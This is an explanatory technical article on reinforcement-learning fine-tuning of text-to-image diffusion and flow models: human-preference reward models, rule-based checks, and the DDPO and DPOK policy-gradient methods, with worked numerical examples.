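# Reinforcement learning fine-tuning of text-to-image diffusion models on human preference rewards

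## How image generators work and what reinforcement learning asks of them

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning of text-to-image models is a second round of training for programs that turn a written description, the prompt, into a picture. In the first round, the model learns to imitate a very large collection of captioned images. In the second, it generates its own pictures, a scoring rule grades them, and its weights are updated to make high-scoring pictures more likely. The score may come from a network that predicts which image people would prefer, an object detector that checks the picture for objects named in the prompt, such as three apples, or a measure as crude as compressed file size. Researchers have fine-tuned diffusion models this way since 2023 and the closely related flow-matching models since 2025. Scores reliably go up, but whether the pictures get better depends on how well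 the score reflects what people want, and most of the method's problems arise when it reflects this poorly.

### Removing noise step by step

A diffusion model learns from ruined images. Take a photograph, add a little random noise to every pixel, and repeat until nothing of the photograph remains. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that a network trained to undo this damage can produce high-quality images from nothing but noise. They used 1,000 rounds of noising. Because the noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve), nobody has to run the rounds one after another. The picture after t rounds is simply

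x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where x_0 is the clean image, ε is one draw of Gaussian noise, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. Training is then a guessing game. Draw an image, a round number t and some noise ε at random, mix them by the formula, give the network x_t and t, and have it predict ε. The loss is the squared difference between its guess and the truth.

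To make a new image, the sampler (the procedure that runs the denoising steps) starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step the network estimates the noise, and the sampler subtracts a small part of that estimate, rescales, and adds some fresh noise:

x_{t−1} = μ_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t · z

μ_θ(x_t, t) = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t))

Here θ stands for the network's weights, ε_θ is its noise estimate, z is the fresh noise, σ_t sets how much of it is added, and α_t is the share of the variance that survives round t of the noising (ᾱ_t is the product of these shares up to t). Every step except the last adds fresh noise because many slightly cleaner pictures could have led to the same noisy one, and the random draw picks among them.

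So each step is a draw from a Gaussian whose centre the network supplies and whose width the designer fixes in advance. That makes the probability of any single step easy to write down:

log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, t)‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

No one can compute the probability of a finished image, because that would require summing over every trajectory, or sequence of partly denoised images, that could have ended in it. Reinforcement learning on diffusion models uses the probabilities of the individual denoising steps instead.

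### Straight lines and velocities

Flow matching starts from a simpler picture. Let t run from 0 to 1, let x_0 be an image and x_1 a draw of pure noise, and join them by a straight line:

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·x_1

A point moving along this line has the constant velocity x_1 − x_0. The network takes x_t and t as input and learns, again by squared error, to predict that velocity. To generate an image, the sampler starts at the noise end and takes small steps against the predicted velocity, x_{t−Δ} = x_t − Δ·v_θ(x_t, t). The starting noise is the only source of randomness, so the same noise and prompt always give the same image.

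If sampling paths were straight, sampling would take only one step. *Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) explains that the paths bend because many image-noise lines cross at the same point, where the network can only learn the average of their directions. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes one fix, in which a trained model generates its own pairs of noise and image and is then retrained on them.

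*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal et al., 2024), the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, compared 61 training formulations, including this straight-line form, rectified flow. Plain rectified flow had an average rank of 5.67 (lower is better), well behind an older noise-predicting diffusion recipe at 2.88. Rectified flow took the lead, at 1.54, only when the model was trained more often on times near the middle of the line, where the velocity is hardest to predict.

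The deterministic sampler is a problem for reinforcement learning because the methods below need a probability for each step, and a step with only one possible outcome has no useful probability. In *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026) interpret much of the work on training flow models by online reinforcement learning as a search for ways around this.

### Latents, prompts and guidance

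Both kinds of model usually work on a compressed form of the image instead of its pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) pointed out that most bits of a digital image encode detail nobody notices, but a diffusion model in pixel space has to process all of it. The strongest such models of the time took 150 to 1,000 GPU-days to train. They used an autoencoder to reduce this computation. Its encoder network shrinks the image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder network turns a latent back into an image. With a shrink factor of 8, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid. All the denoising happens on the grid, and the decoder runs once at the end. So x_t in the formulas above usually means a noisy latent, and a reward that depends on the image itself can be computed only after decoding.

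A text encoder, itself a neural network, turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. In the design of Rombach and colleagues, attention layers inside the denoiser let each part of the grid use those numbers. The mathematics hardly changes, since the noise estimate only gains the prompt c as an input and becomes ε_θ(x_t, t, c).

Samplers commonly exaggerate the prompt's influence as well. The standard trick comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blanked out the condition at random, so that one network learned to denoise both with and without it. (Blanking 10 or 20 per cent of the time worked about equally well, and 50 per cent worked worse.) During sampling they ran the network twice at each step and pushed the estimate away from the unconditional answer:

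ε̃ = (1 + w)·ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − w·ε_θ(x_t, t)

With w = 0, this is the ordinary conditional model. Ho and Salimans used class labels such as "malamute" as conditions; in text models, the blank is an empty caption. On small ImageNet images, raising w from 0 to 4 increased the Inception score, which rewards images that a classifier can label with confidence, from 54 to 260. FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images where lower is better, improved slightly from 1.80 to 1.55 at w = 0.1 and then rose to 26. Individual images became crisper but less varied, and strong guidance saturated their colours. One therefore has to check the guidance setting before attributing these effects to a later round of training.

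### Raising the probability of what scored well

In reinforcement learning, a state is the situation the learner is in, an action is what it does next, and the policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The reward is a number that grades the outcome. For an image generator, the state is the partly denoised latent and the prompt, the action is the next latent, and the model receives the reward only when the image is finished.

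The basic tool is the policy gradient, in its oldest form called REINFORCE. Write r(x) for the reward of a sample x, p_θ(x) for its probability, and J(θ) for the expected reward. Then

J(θ) = Σ_x p_θ(x)·r(x)

∇J(θ) = Σ_x r(x)·∇p_θ(x)

∇J(θ) = Σ_x p_θ(x)·r(x)·∇log p_θ(x) = E[r(x)·∇log p_θ(x)]

The last line uses only the fact that ∇log p equals ∇p divided by p, and it turns the sum into an average that sampling can estimate. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online book on the subject, describes the quantity being averaged as the product of the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely and a number for how good the action was. When x is a whole trajectory, its probability is a product over steps, so the logarithm becomes a sum of the Gaussian terms given earlier. The method needs only the value of r, not its gradient, so a file-size counter can supply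 the reward as well as a neural network can.

Using the raw reward as the multiplier makes updates noisy. If two samples score 7 and 8, the formula pushes up the probability of both, and training favors the better one only over many updates. Subtracting a baseline b, such as the average of 7.5, turns the scores into advantages of −0.5 and +0.5. The subtraction does not bias the gradient, because E[b·∇log p_θ(x)] = b·∇Σ_x p_θ(x), which is zero since the probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights are. PPO, described next, usually trains a second network to predict the baseline, while GRPO uses the average reward over a group of samples for the same prompt.

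Generating samples is expensive, so it is tempting to take several updates from one batch. After the first update, though, the samples come from a model that no longer exists. The importance ratio ρ corrects for this: it is the probability of the sampled step under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the paper that introduced PPO, added a brake. With A for the advantage, they maximised the average of

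min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A)

where clip forces ρ into the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose A = +1. Once ρ passes 1.2 the expression stays at 1.2, and there is nothing more to gain by making the step still more probable. If ρ has instead dropped to 0.5, the expression equals 0.5 and the gradient still pulls it back up. For a bad step, with A = −1, it goes flat once ρ falls below 0.8. Clipping thus removes the incentive to overdo a good change and leaves the correction of bad ones intact.

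Clipping at this range averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The best version that instead penalized the size of each update averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, which was negative because of one task that went very badly. The experiments used tiny networks to control simulated robots, so they give a reason to try clipping on image models but little more.

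### Staying near the reference model

Clipping limits one update. A thousand small updates can still carry a model a long way from where it began, and Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, worried about exactly that: a model trained on reward alone may overfit to the reward and lose skill it had before. The usual remedy is to keep a frozen copy from before fine-tuning, the reference model, and charge for distance from it. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

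KL(p‖p_ref) = E[log(p(x)/p_ref(x))], averaged over samples from p

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree, and large when the new model often makes images that the reference model would almost never make. For two Gaussian steps with the same standard deviation σ_t, it equals the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ_t².

Now let training maximise E[r(x)] − β·KL(p‖p_ref), where β sets the price of drifting. The best possible distribution has a closed form:

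p*(x) ∝ p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β)

To prove this, let Z be the sum of the right-hand side over all x. The objective then equals β·log Z − β·KL(p‖p*). Since Z does not depend on p and a KL divergence is never negative, p = p* maximizes the objective. Nahim and colleagues give the same solution for control problems, but they write the penalty weight as 1/β, so a larger β means a weaker penalty in their version.

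Suppose the prompt asks for a red cube on top of a blue sphere, and the reference model can produce only two images. It produces image A, which matches the prompt, 20 per cent of the time, and image B, with the cube beside the sphere, 80 per cent of the time. If the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, the formula multiplies the odds of A by exp(1/β). The share of A rises to 40 per cent at β = 1, 65 per cent at β = 0.5, and 99.98 per cent at β = 0.1.

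A small β also amplifies mistakes in the reward. If we add a garish image C that the reference model makes once in a thousand tries and the reward wrongly scores at 2, C makes up about half a per cent of the output at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 0.1. Gaussian steps give no latent a probability of exactly zero, so a large enough error in the reward can make almost any image common. Real training runs stop well before they reach p*, so the formula describes the optimum of the objective, not what a given run will produce.

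### What imitation leaves out

One reason to fine-tune on a reward, rather than extend the first round of training, is that a better likelihood (a closer statistical fit to the data) does not necessarily mean better pictures. Ho and colleagues trained on small photographs with two versions of their loss. The version that follows the likelihood bound exactly fit the data better (3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75) but produced much worse images (an FID of 13.51 against 3.17). They found that more than half of the description length encoded detail that no viewer can perceive.

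Esser and colleagues, by contrast, found that as their models grew, lower validation loss correlated strongly with higher human ratings and better scores on tests of prompt-following. Both findings can hold, because a falling loss is a good sign within one recipe but a poor basis for comparing different recipes. They also caution that the losses of different formulations need not track sample quality.

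But even a model that minimized the loss perfectly would only imitate its training set, producing blurry snapshots and pictures that loosely match their captions as often as the set contains them. The popularity of guidance suggests that users want more than imitation, since any w above 0 deliberately departs from the distribution the model has learned. Fan and colleagues reported that the models of 2023 had trouble composing several objects and rendering specified colours and counts. Scale has since helped with such prompts. However, the loss still sums squared errors over the whole latent, so a sixth finger adds about as much to it as an equally large error in a patch of sky, though viewers are much more likely to notice the finger.

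## Scoring images with preference models and automatic checks

A training run produces far more images than people could grade. Researchers therefore ask people to choose among a limited set of images, then train a network, called the reward model, to predict their choices among new ones. When a program can check whether an image meets a request, researchers can write a fixed test instead.

### From choices to scores

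Most people find it easier to pick the better of two pictures than to decide whether one picture deserves a 6 or a 7. Reward models therefore usually learn from pairs: two images for the same prompt c, and a record of which one somebody chose. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns such records into scores. It gives each image a number r and assumes that

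P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, c) − r(B, c))))

The probability that a person prefers image A to image B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. It is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when A leads by 1, and 88 per cent when A leads by 2.

Training fits the scores by minimising the negative log of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when they chose B. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model assigned to the option the person didn't choose, so less probable choices change the network more. The gradient's size is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

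The formula uses only the difference between two images' scores. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt changes no predicted choice, so the data can't show whether a good picture of a cat should score higher than a mediocre picture of a cathedral. This does little harm in reinforcement learning with a per-prompt baseline, because subtracting the prompt's average score removes the offset. A bigger problem is the assumption that one score per image is enough to predict people's choices. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, the model predicts that A beats C 88 per cent of the time, but the actual rate may well be different in a group with mixed tastes.

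### The early scorers

The oldest scorer still in wide use was trained on ratings of individual images rather than comparisons. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, wanted to find the best-looking pictures among the billions collected from the web by LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. He gathered 176,000 ratings of AI-generated pictures, plus ratings of 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs from a photography website, all from 1 to 10 for how much people liked the image. The predictor is a small linear model that computes a weighted sum of the image's CLIP embedding, a list of numbers summarising the image. CLIP is a network that maps images and captions into a shared space where matching ones lie close together. Some deeper networks Schuhmann tried had slightly lower error, but he kept the linear model because its rankings looked best to him.

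The LAION aesthetic predictor takes no prompt as input, so an attractive image can score highly even if it doesn't match the prompt. The predictor also influenced the generators that people later fine-tuned, because Stable Diffusion's developers trained the first version on the 600 million images that the predictor had scored 5 or higher. Using the same predictor as a reward therefore optimizes for a quality that was already used to select the training data.

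In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined which images the predictor scores highly. On WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 artworks, none of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or more, while 168 of 170 pictures by Antoine Blanchard, a painter of Paris streets, passed 6.5. Only one of 762 pictures by Picasso did. In the LAION data, captions of images above 6.5 mentioned women more often than expected by chance, and men or LGBTQ+ people less often. Taylor and colleagues connect this to the raters, who were mostly English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. Some of the gaps they found between cultures may instead arise because museum collections of ancient art consist largely of photographed objects, and the predictor gives flat, figurative pictures higher scores. NVIDIA's *Aesthetic Classifier*, a component for curating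 image datasets, still uses the predictor.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained *ImageReward* on human comparisons to score an image given its prompt. They collected 8,878 prompts written by real users, each with four to nine images, and paid annotators to rate every image for its match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank the images for each prompt. The rankings gave 136,892 pairs. The network starts from BLIP, a vision-language model, combines its image and text features through attention layers, and outputs a single score. They trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss above and froze part of BLIP because the network overfitted quickly.

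On 6,399 held-out comparisons, ImageReward matched the annotators' choices 65.1 per cent of the time, close to the 65.3 per cent rate at which two annotators agreed with each other. Plain CLIP similarity matched their choices 54.8 per cent of the time. Doubling ImageReward's training prompts from 4,000 to 8,000 raised its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The same paper used ImageReward to fine-tune a generator directly, by passing the reward's gradient back into it.

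Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, argued that the best person to judge an image is whoever asked for it. They built a free web application where users typed a prompt, received two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image and the user chose again. The version they trained on holds 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. Their scorer, PickScore, is a fine-tuned version of a large CLIP model:

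r(x, c) = T · (text vector of c) · (image vector of x)

where T is a learned constant. For a tie, the training target is 50 per cent for each image. Fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.0 per cent for human experts, a result Kirstain and colleagues called superhuman. Random guessing, however, scores 56.8 per cent on their measure because it gives half a point when either the label or the prediction is a tie. The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues and, unlike the users, did not know what picture the prompt's writer had in mind. With 500 test examples, each figure also has a sampling error of about two percentage points, nearly the size of the gap between them.

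Many papers now report PickScore values, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between two of them into a predicted preference. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) lists one method at 23.1 and the earlier method it builds on at 22.5. If both numbers are on PickScore's training scale, the gap of 0.6 corresponds to a predicted preference of 65 per cent for the newer method's image, a noticeable but modest improvement.

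The scorer may also have learned from Pick-a-Pic to give saturated images higher scores. Strong guidance saturates colours, and many pairs in the dataset compare images made at different guidance scales. Users usually preferred a scale of 9 to one of 3.

In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) tried to remove two biases in the earlier data. The images came almost entirely from Stable Diffusion and its relatives, and the prompts were full of stock phrases. In DiffusionDB, the public collection from which ImageReward's prompts came, about 15 per cent of prompts name the same illustrator, Greg Rutkowski. Wu and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite such prompts as plain sentences, generated images with nine different models, added real photographs, and collected 798,090 choices from 57 hired annotators and checkers. The resulting scorer, HPS v2, is again a fine-tuned CLIP.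 It reached 83.3 per cent accuracy on its own test set, but that figure is somewhat inflated because they tuned the training settings for accuracy on the same set. On ImageReward's test set, HPS v2 reached 65.7 per cent.

### Scorers built on vision-language models

CLIP summarises the prompt and the image separately and then compares only the summaries, which limits how well it can check details. Newer scorers are built on vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input and process them together with the text.

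In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a preference model on 1.17 million comparisons covering 16 generators and high-quality photographs. HPSv3 uses Qwen2-VL, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and predicts a mean score and a standard deviation for each image. To compare two images, it averages the Bradley–Terry probability over scores drawn from their two Gaussians. A large standard deviation pulls the prediction towards 50 per cent, so the model can give less confident predictions on close calls.

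Using a larger model improves accuracy much more than modelling uncertainty does. Under the same training conditions, a CLIP scorer reached 63.5 per cent on the new test set, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL reached 66.3, and the 7-billion one reached 76.3 with the ordinary loss. Adding the standard deviation raised this to 76.9. Ma and colleagues also used several scorers to pick and refine images from four generators. In a study with 100 text-image pairs, people preferred the results chosen with HPSv3 to those chosen with ImageReward 87 per cent of the time. The images chosen with PickScore had oversaturated colours, as one would expect from its training data.

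HPSv3 still partly reflects the taste of 2022. For the photographs meant to mark the upper end of quality in its dataset, Ma and colleagues kept the top 10 per cent of each category as scored by an aesthetic predictor, apparently LAION's.

A vision-language model can also act as a scorer through its text output. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, describe UnifiedReward as a fine-tuned model of this kind that analyses an image and then writes down a score. RewardDance instead takes its score from the probability of a particular answer word. For a yes-or-no question about the image, such a score can be

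r = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

so if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the reward is 0.75. Reading the probabilities gives a continuous reward, where the written answer alone would give only 0 or 1.

Written scores can be coarse. UnifiedReward often gave both images the same score on pairs that Hong and colleagues built to test for visible defects. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Pref-GRPO* that both UnifiedReward and HPS v2 give nearly equal scores to similar images from the same prompt. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so four images scoring 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704 produce the same advantages as four scoring 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Differences of a thousandth, which may be just noise in the reward model, then affect training as much as real differences in quality.

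Newer scorers have not replaced the older ones. Among the reinforcement learning methods that Hong and colleagues list, DanceGRPO trains on CLIP similarity and HPS v2.1, an update of HPS v2, while Flow-GRPO uses PickScore and an object check. The survey by Liu and colleagues repeatedly reports progress as measured by PickScore and HPS v2.1. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) audits the LAION predictor, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 for bias. Using familiar scorers makes it easier to compare new results with old ones, but grading a model with PickScore after training it on PickScore shows only that the optimisation worked.

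### How often people agree

The table gives Ma and colleagues' figures for the percentage of human choices that each scorer predicts correctly on four test sets. The last row shows how well one person predicts another's choice, using figures from the papers that introduced the first three datasets.

| Scorer | HPS v2 test | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test | HPSv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 59.9 |
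| ImageReward | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 | 65.6 |
| HPS v2 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 | 76.9 |
| Another person | 78.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 | – |

The LAION predictor, which ignores the prompt, gets 76.8 per cent on the HPS v2 test but does no better than chance on Pick-a-Pic, probably because the HPS v2 test compares generators of very different quality. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed 93.1 per cent of the time when choosing between an image from GLIDE, an early diffusion model, and one from Stable Diffusion 2.0. They agreed only 65.2 per cent of the time when choosing between images from two versions of Stable Diffusion. Reinforcement learning compares images that one model made from one prompt, which is much closer to comparing two versions of Stable Diffusion, so a scorer's accuracy on easy pairs is weak evidence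 that it can rank such images.

Disagreement between people limits a reward model's accuracy, but the best possible model can still match a random person more often than two people match each other. Suppose that for every pair of images, a share m of people (at least half) prefers the same one. Two people drawn at random then agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², while a model that always picks the majority's favourite matches a random person with probability m, which is higher. In the ImageReward data, annotators agreed 65.3 per cent of the time, which corresponds to m = 0.78. If some pairs are clear and others are nearly coin tosses, the limit is lower, but it cannot fall below the agreement rate. The best possible scorer would therefore get between 65 and 78 per cent on such data, so HPSv3's 66.8 could be close to the limit or well short of it. For the HPS v2 data, the same calculation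 gives a range of 78 to 87 per cent, and both HPS v2 and HPSv3 score within it.

A network can predict people's choices better than another person does, even if its taste is no better than anyone's, because it has learned the average of many people's choices, while each person has their own preferences.

Ma and colleagues tried to raise agreement between annotators while collecting the labels. They had 9 to 19 people label each pair, and accepted only annotators who matched the labels of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. They report an average "convergence" of 76.5 per cent, against 59.9 for the HPS v2 data. Wu and colleagues found 78.1 per cent for the same data, which must be a different measure, so only the comparison within the HPSv3 paper is very informative. Some of the gain may come from more careful labelling, but some probably comes from choosing annotators whose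 taste resembles that of the artists. Ma and colleagues also trained mostly on pairs with high agreement, which removes both mislabelled examples and real differences of opinion.

Other researchers preserve the differences between users' preferences. The usual single-score model cannot distinguish a picture that half of the users love and half dislike from one that nobody cares about. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses Pick-a-Pic because the dataset records which user made each choice, and fits personalised rewards to the 631 users with the most comparisons.

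### Checks by rule

For some requests there is little to disagree about, since a picture either contains three apples or it does not. GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, automates such checks with an object detector, a network that draws a labelled box around each object it finds and attaches a confidence to it. The program discards boxes with low confidence and applies a simple test to the rest:

- For a count, the number of boxes labelled "apple" must be exactly three.
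- For a colour, the program cuts out the object and uses CLIP to find the closest match in a list of colour names.
- For a position, such as a dog to the left of a bench, it compares the centres of the two boxes.

An image passes only if it gets everything in the prompt right, and the benchmark score is the average of the pass rates for each type of task. If this pass or fail result is used as the training reward and every image in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Partial credit avoids this. For example, if the prompt asks for three apples and the check finds n, the reward can be 1 − |n − 3|/3, which gives 0.67 for two apples and 0.33 for one.

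Rewards for written text work similarly. Optical character recognition software transcribes the lettering it finds in the image, and the program counts the single-letter edits (insertions, deletions or replacements) needed to turn the transcript into the requested text. The reward is 1 minus the ratio of edits to the length of the requested text, with a floor of zero. If the prompt asks for a shop sign reading "BAKERY" and the software returns "BAKRY", one edit for six letters gives a reward of 0.83.

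These rewards avoid the problem of taste, but they are subject to the errors of the networks that detect objects and read text. Compressed file size, used in the first policy-gradient experiments, is one of the few rewards without such errors. A detector may count a reflection as a fourth apple, and a text reader may correctly transcribe letters that a person would find ugly or misshapen. The checks also don't cover anything outside the request, so three apples floating in a grey void pass as easily as three apples in a convincing bowl.

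GenEval's detector is fixed while the generators keep changing, so agreement with people on images from 2023 does not guarantee agreement on current ones. GenEval also tests a narrow range of skills. Wang and colleagues compared it with their own benchmark, UniGenBench, which uses 600 prompts and divides prompt-following into 27 finer skills. By their count, GenEval covers only a few of these: counts, colours, matching features to objects, and simple layout. UniGenBench also tests skills such as negation, comparison and logical reasoning. Each prompt has one to five points to check, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's vision-language model, judges whether the image satisfies them. Strong generators do well on style and world knowledge in this test and worst on logical reasoning, a weakness that would not show up in a high GenEval score. UniGenBench achieves its wider coverage by replacing the detector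 with a much less transparent model, whose judgements also need to be compared with those of people.

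## The first policy-gradient methods, DDPO and DPOK, 2023

A scorer can improve a generator without reinforcement learning. The simplest method is to train the generator as usual on its own images, giving more weight to those that scored well. Lee, Liu and colleagues tried this on Stable Diffusion v1.5 in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (February 2023). Two papers in May replaced the weighting with policy gradients, and both compared their methods with the weighted approach.

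### Training on weighted samples

Lee and colleagues generated 27,528 images from about 2,700 plain prompts, which combined an object with a colour, a number, a background or all three. Labellers marked each image as a good or a bad match. They accepted 70 per cent of the images for colour prompts but only 34 per cent of those for counting prompts. A small network on top of CLIP learned to predict the marks, and its output r(x, c) became a weight in the fine-tuning loss:

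L(θ) = E_gen[−r(x, c)·log p_θ(x | c)] + β·E_web[−log p_θ(x | c)]

E_gen is an average over images that the original model generated. E_web is an average over 625,000 captioned web images, and this term keeps the model close to ordinary pictures.

Nine raters then compared the fine-tuned model with the original on 120 prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven raters found that the fine-tuned model's images matched the prompt better. Image quality fell slightly. Some images were oversaturated, some contained duplicated objects, and some prompts produced less varied images. FID against real photographs rose from 13.97 to 16.76, and reached 26.59 when Lee and colleagues trained on the labelled images alone.

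A simpler method did nearly as well without fine-tuning: generate 16 images per prompt with the original model and keep the four with the highest r. At least seven raters preferred these to random samples for prompt match in 46 per cent of comparisons, with no loss of quality. Compared directly with this selection, the fine-tuned model won on prompt match (20 per cent of comparisons to 10, again counting only clear majorities) but lost on quality (3 to 20). So most of the benefit came from having a decent scorer. The practical case for training is that selection requires generating four times as many images every time somebody uses the model.

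### Why weighting only approximates the goal

Suppose the model could fit the first term of the loss perfectly. The result would be

p(x | c) ∝ p_ref(x | c)·r(x, c)

Training multiplies the probability of an image with a reward of 0.8 by twice the factor it applies to an image with a reward of 0.4. This improves the model's reward but leaves it far below the highest the model could reach, and more training on the same images doesn't bring it closer.

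Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated the method of Lee and colleagues as roughly one round of a general procedure called reward-weighted regression (RWR). RWR samples from the current model, trains on those samples weighted by reward, and repeats. The weight is usually exp(k·r), with k constant, so that every weight is positive. A perfect round multiplies the model's distribution by exp(k·r), giving the KL-penalised optimum from the first section with k = 1/β. Each round therefore increases reward only within a limited distance of the model that made the samples.

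The loss also contains log p_θ(x | c), which nobody can compute for a finished image, so RWR uses the denoising loss instead. That loss comes from a bound on the likelihood, with the terms reweighted to produce better images. Minimizing it on reward-weighted samples need not produce the distribution that the weights describe. Black (2023), in *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning*, a blog post about the paper of the same name, attributes RWR's weaker results to these "two levels of approximation".

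### Denoising as a series of decisions

Black and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), and Fan and colleagues, mostly at Google and several universities, developed DPOK (diffusion policy optimization with KL regularization). The two groups independently found the same way to work around the missing likelihood. Two of the DPOK researchers had already used policy gradients on small diffusion models, aiming to make good images in fewer steps.

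Both papers describe the sampler as an agent that makes a fixed number of decisions:

- The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image: (c, t, x_t).
- The action is the next, slightly cleaner image, x_{t−1}.
- The policy is the sampler's Gaussian, p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c).
- The next state is (c, t−1, x_{t−1}), with no further randomness.
- The reward is r(x_0, c) after the last step and zero before it.

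In this form the difference between the image's likelihood and a step's likelihood is easy to see. The probability of the finished image is an integral over everything that could have come before it:

p_θ(x_0 | c) = ∫ p(x_T)·∏_t p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) dx_1 … dx_T

No one can evaluate this integral for a real model. Every factor inside it, however, is a Gaussian with a known width and a centre that the network has just computed, so its value is exact. And the policy gradient needs only the factors. In the formula from the first section, the logarithm turns the product over steps into a sum:

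∇J(θ) = E[r(x_0, c)·Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)]

The starting noise drops out because its distribution doesn't depend on the weights. What was an impossible integral over intermediate images has become an average over trajectories, and the sampler produces those anyway. (Fan and colleagues prove the formula under the condition that the trajectory's probability times the reward, and the gradient of that product, are continuous in θ.)

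For a single latent number, each term of the sum is

∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = (x_{t−1} − μ_θ)/σ_t² · ∇μ_θ

The difference x_{t−1} − μ_θ is the noise the sampler added at that step. The update moves the Gaussian's mean towards the sampled x_{t−1} if the finished image scored above average, and away from it if the image scored below average. Every step in a trajectory gets the same score, even steps that had no effect on it. Only averaging over many images separates useful updates from irrelevant ones, which is why these methods need tens of thousands of samples.

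### The two DDPO estimators

The formula above is already a usable algorithm. Black and colleagues call it DDPO_SF, after the score function, another name for ∇log p:

g_SF = E[Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)·r(x_0, c)]

The average runs over trajectories from the current model, so each batch of images is good for one update. To take several updates per batch, they weight each step by its importance ratio:

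g_IS = E_old[Σ_t (p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) / p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c))·∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)·r(x_0, c)]

Here p_old is the model that generated the images, and E_old averages over its trajectories. This version, DDPO_IS, is PPO applied to denoising. Its ratio corrects only the current step. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the steps in the trajectory, but the variance of that product would be too high for it to be useful. The one-step ratio is accurate only while the model being trained stays close to p_old, so DDPO_IS also needs clipping.

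In the experiments, DDPO generated 256 images at a time with 50 denoising steps each. DDPO_SF made one update per batch and DDPO_IS made four. Both normalised each prompt's rewards using a running mean and standard deviation, which served as the baseline. The text encoder and the autoencoder stayed frozen.

With guidance, the sampler draws each step from a Gaussian centred on the guided noise estimate, so Black and colleagues trained on that estimate. They used a guidance weight of 5 (w = 4 in the notation of the first section). When they trained only the conditional estimate in a test with RWR, results got worse after the first round, probably because the guidance weight no longer suited the network after each update.

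### One step in numbers

Take a latent with a single number in it. The old model centres a step at 0.50, the updated model centres it at 0.52, the standard deviation σ is 0.1, and the sampler drew 0.60. The log of the importance ratio is the difference between two squared distances:

log ρ = ((0.60 − 0.50)² − (0.60 − 0.52)²) / (2 · 0.1²) = (0.0100 − 0.0064) / 0.02 = 0.18

So ρ = exp(0.18), or about 1.20. The update has made this draw 20 per cent more probable, just inside the limit of 1.2 that PPO used for simulated robots. The KL divergence between the two Gaussians is

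(0.52 − 0.50)² / (2 · 0.1²) = 0.0004 / 0.02 = 0.02

which looks harmless.

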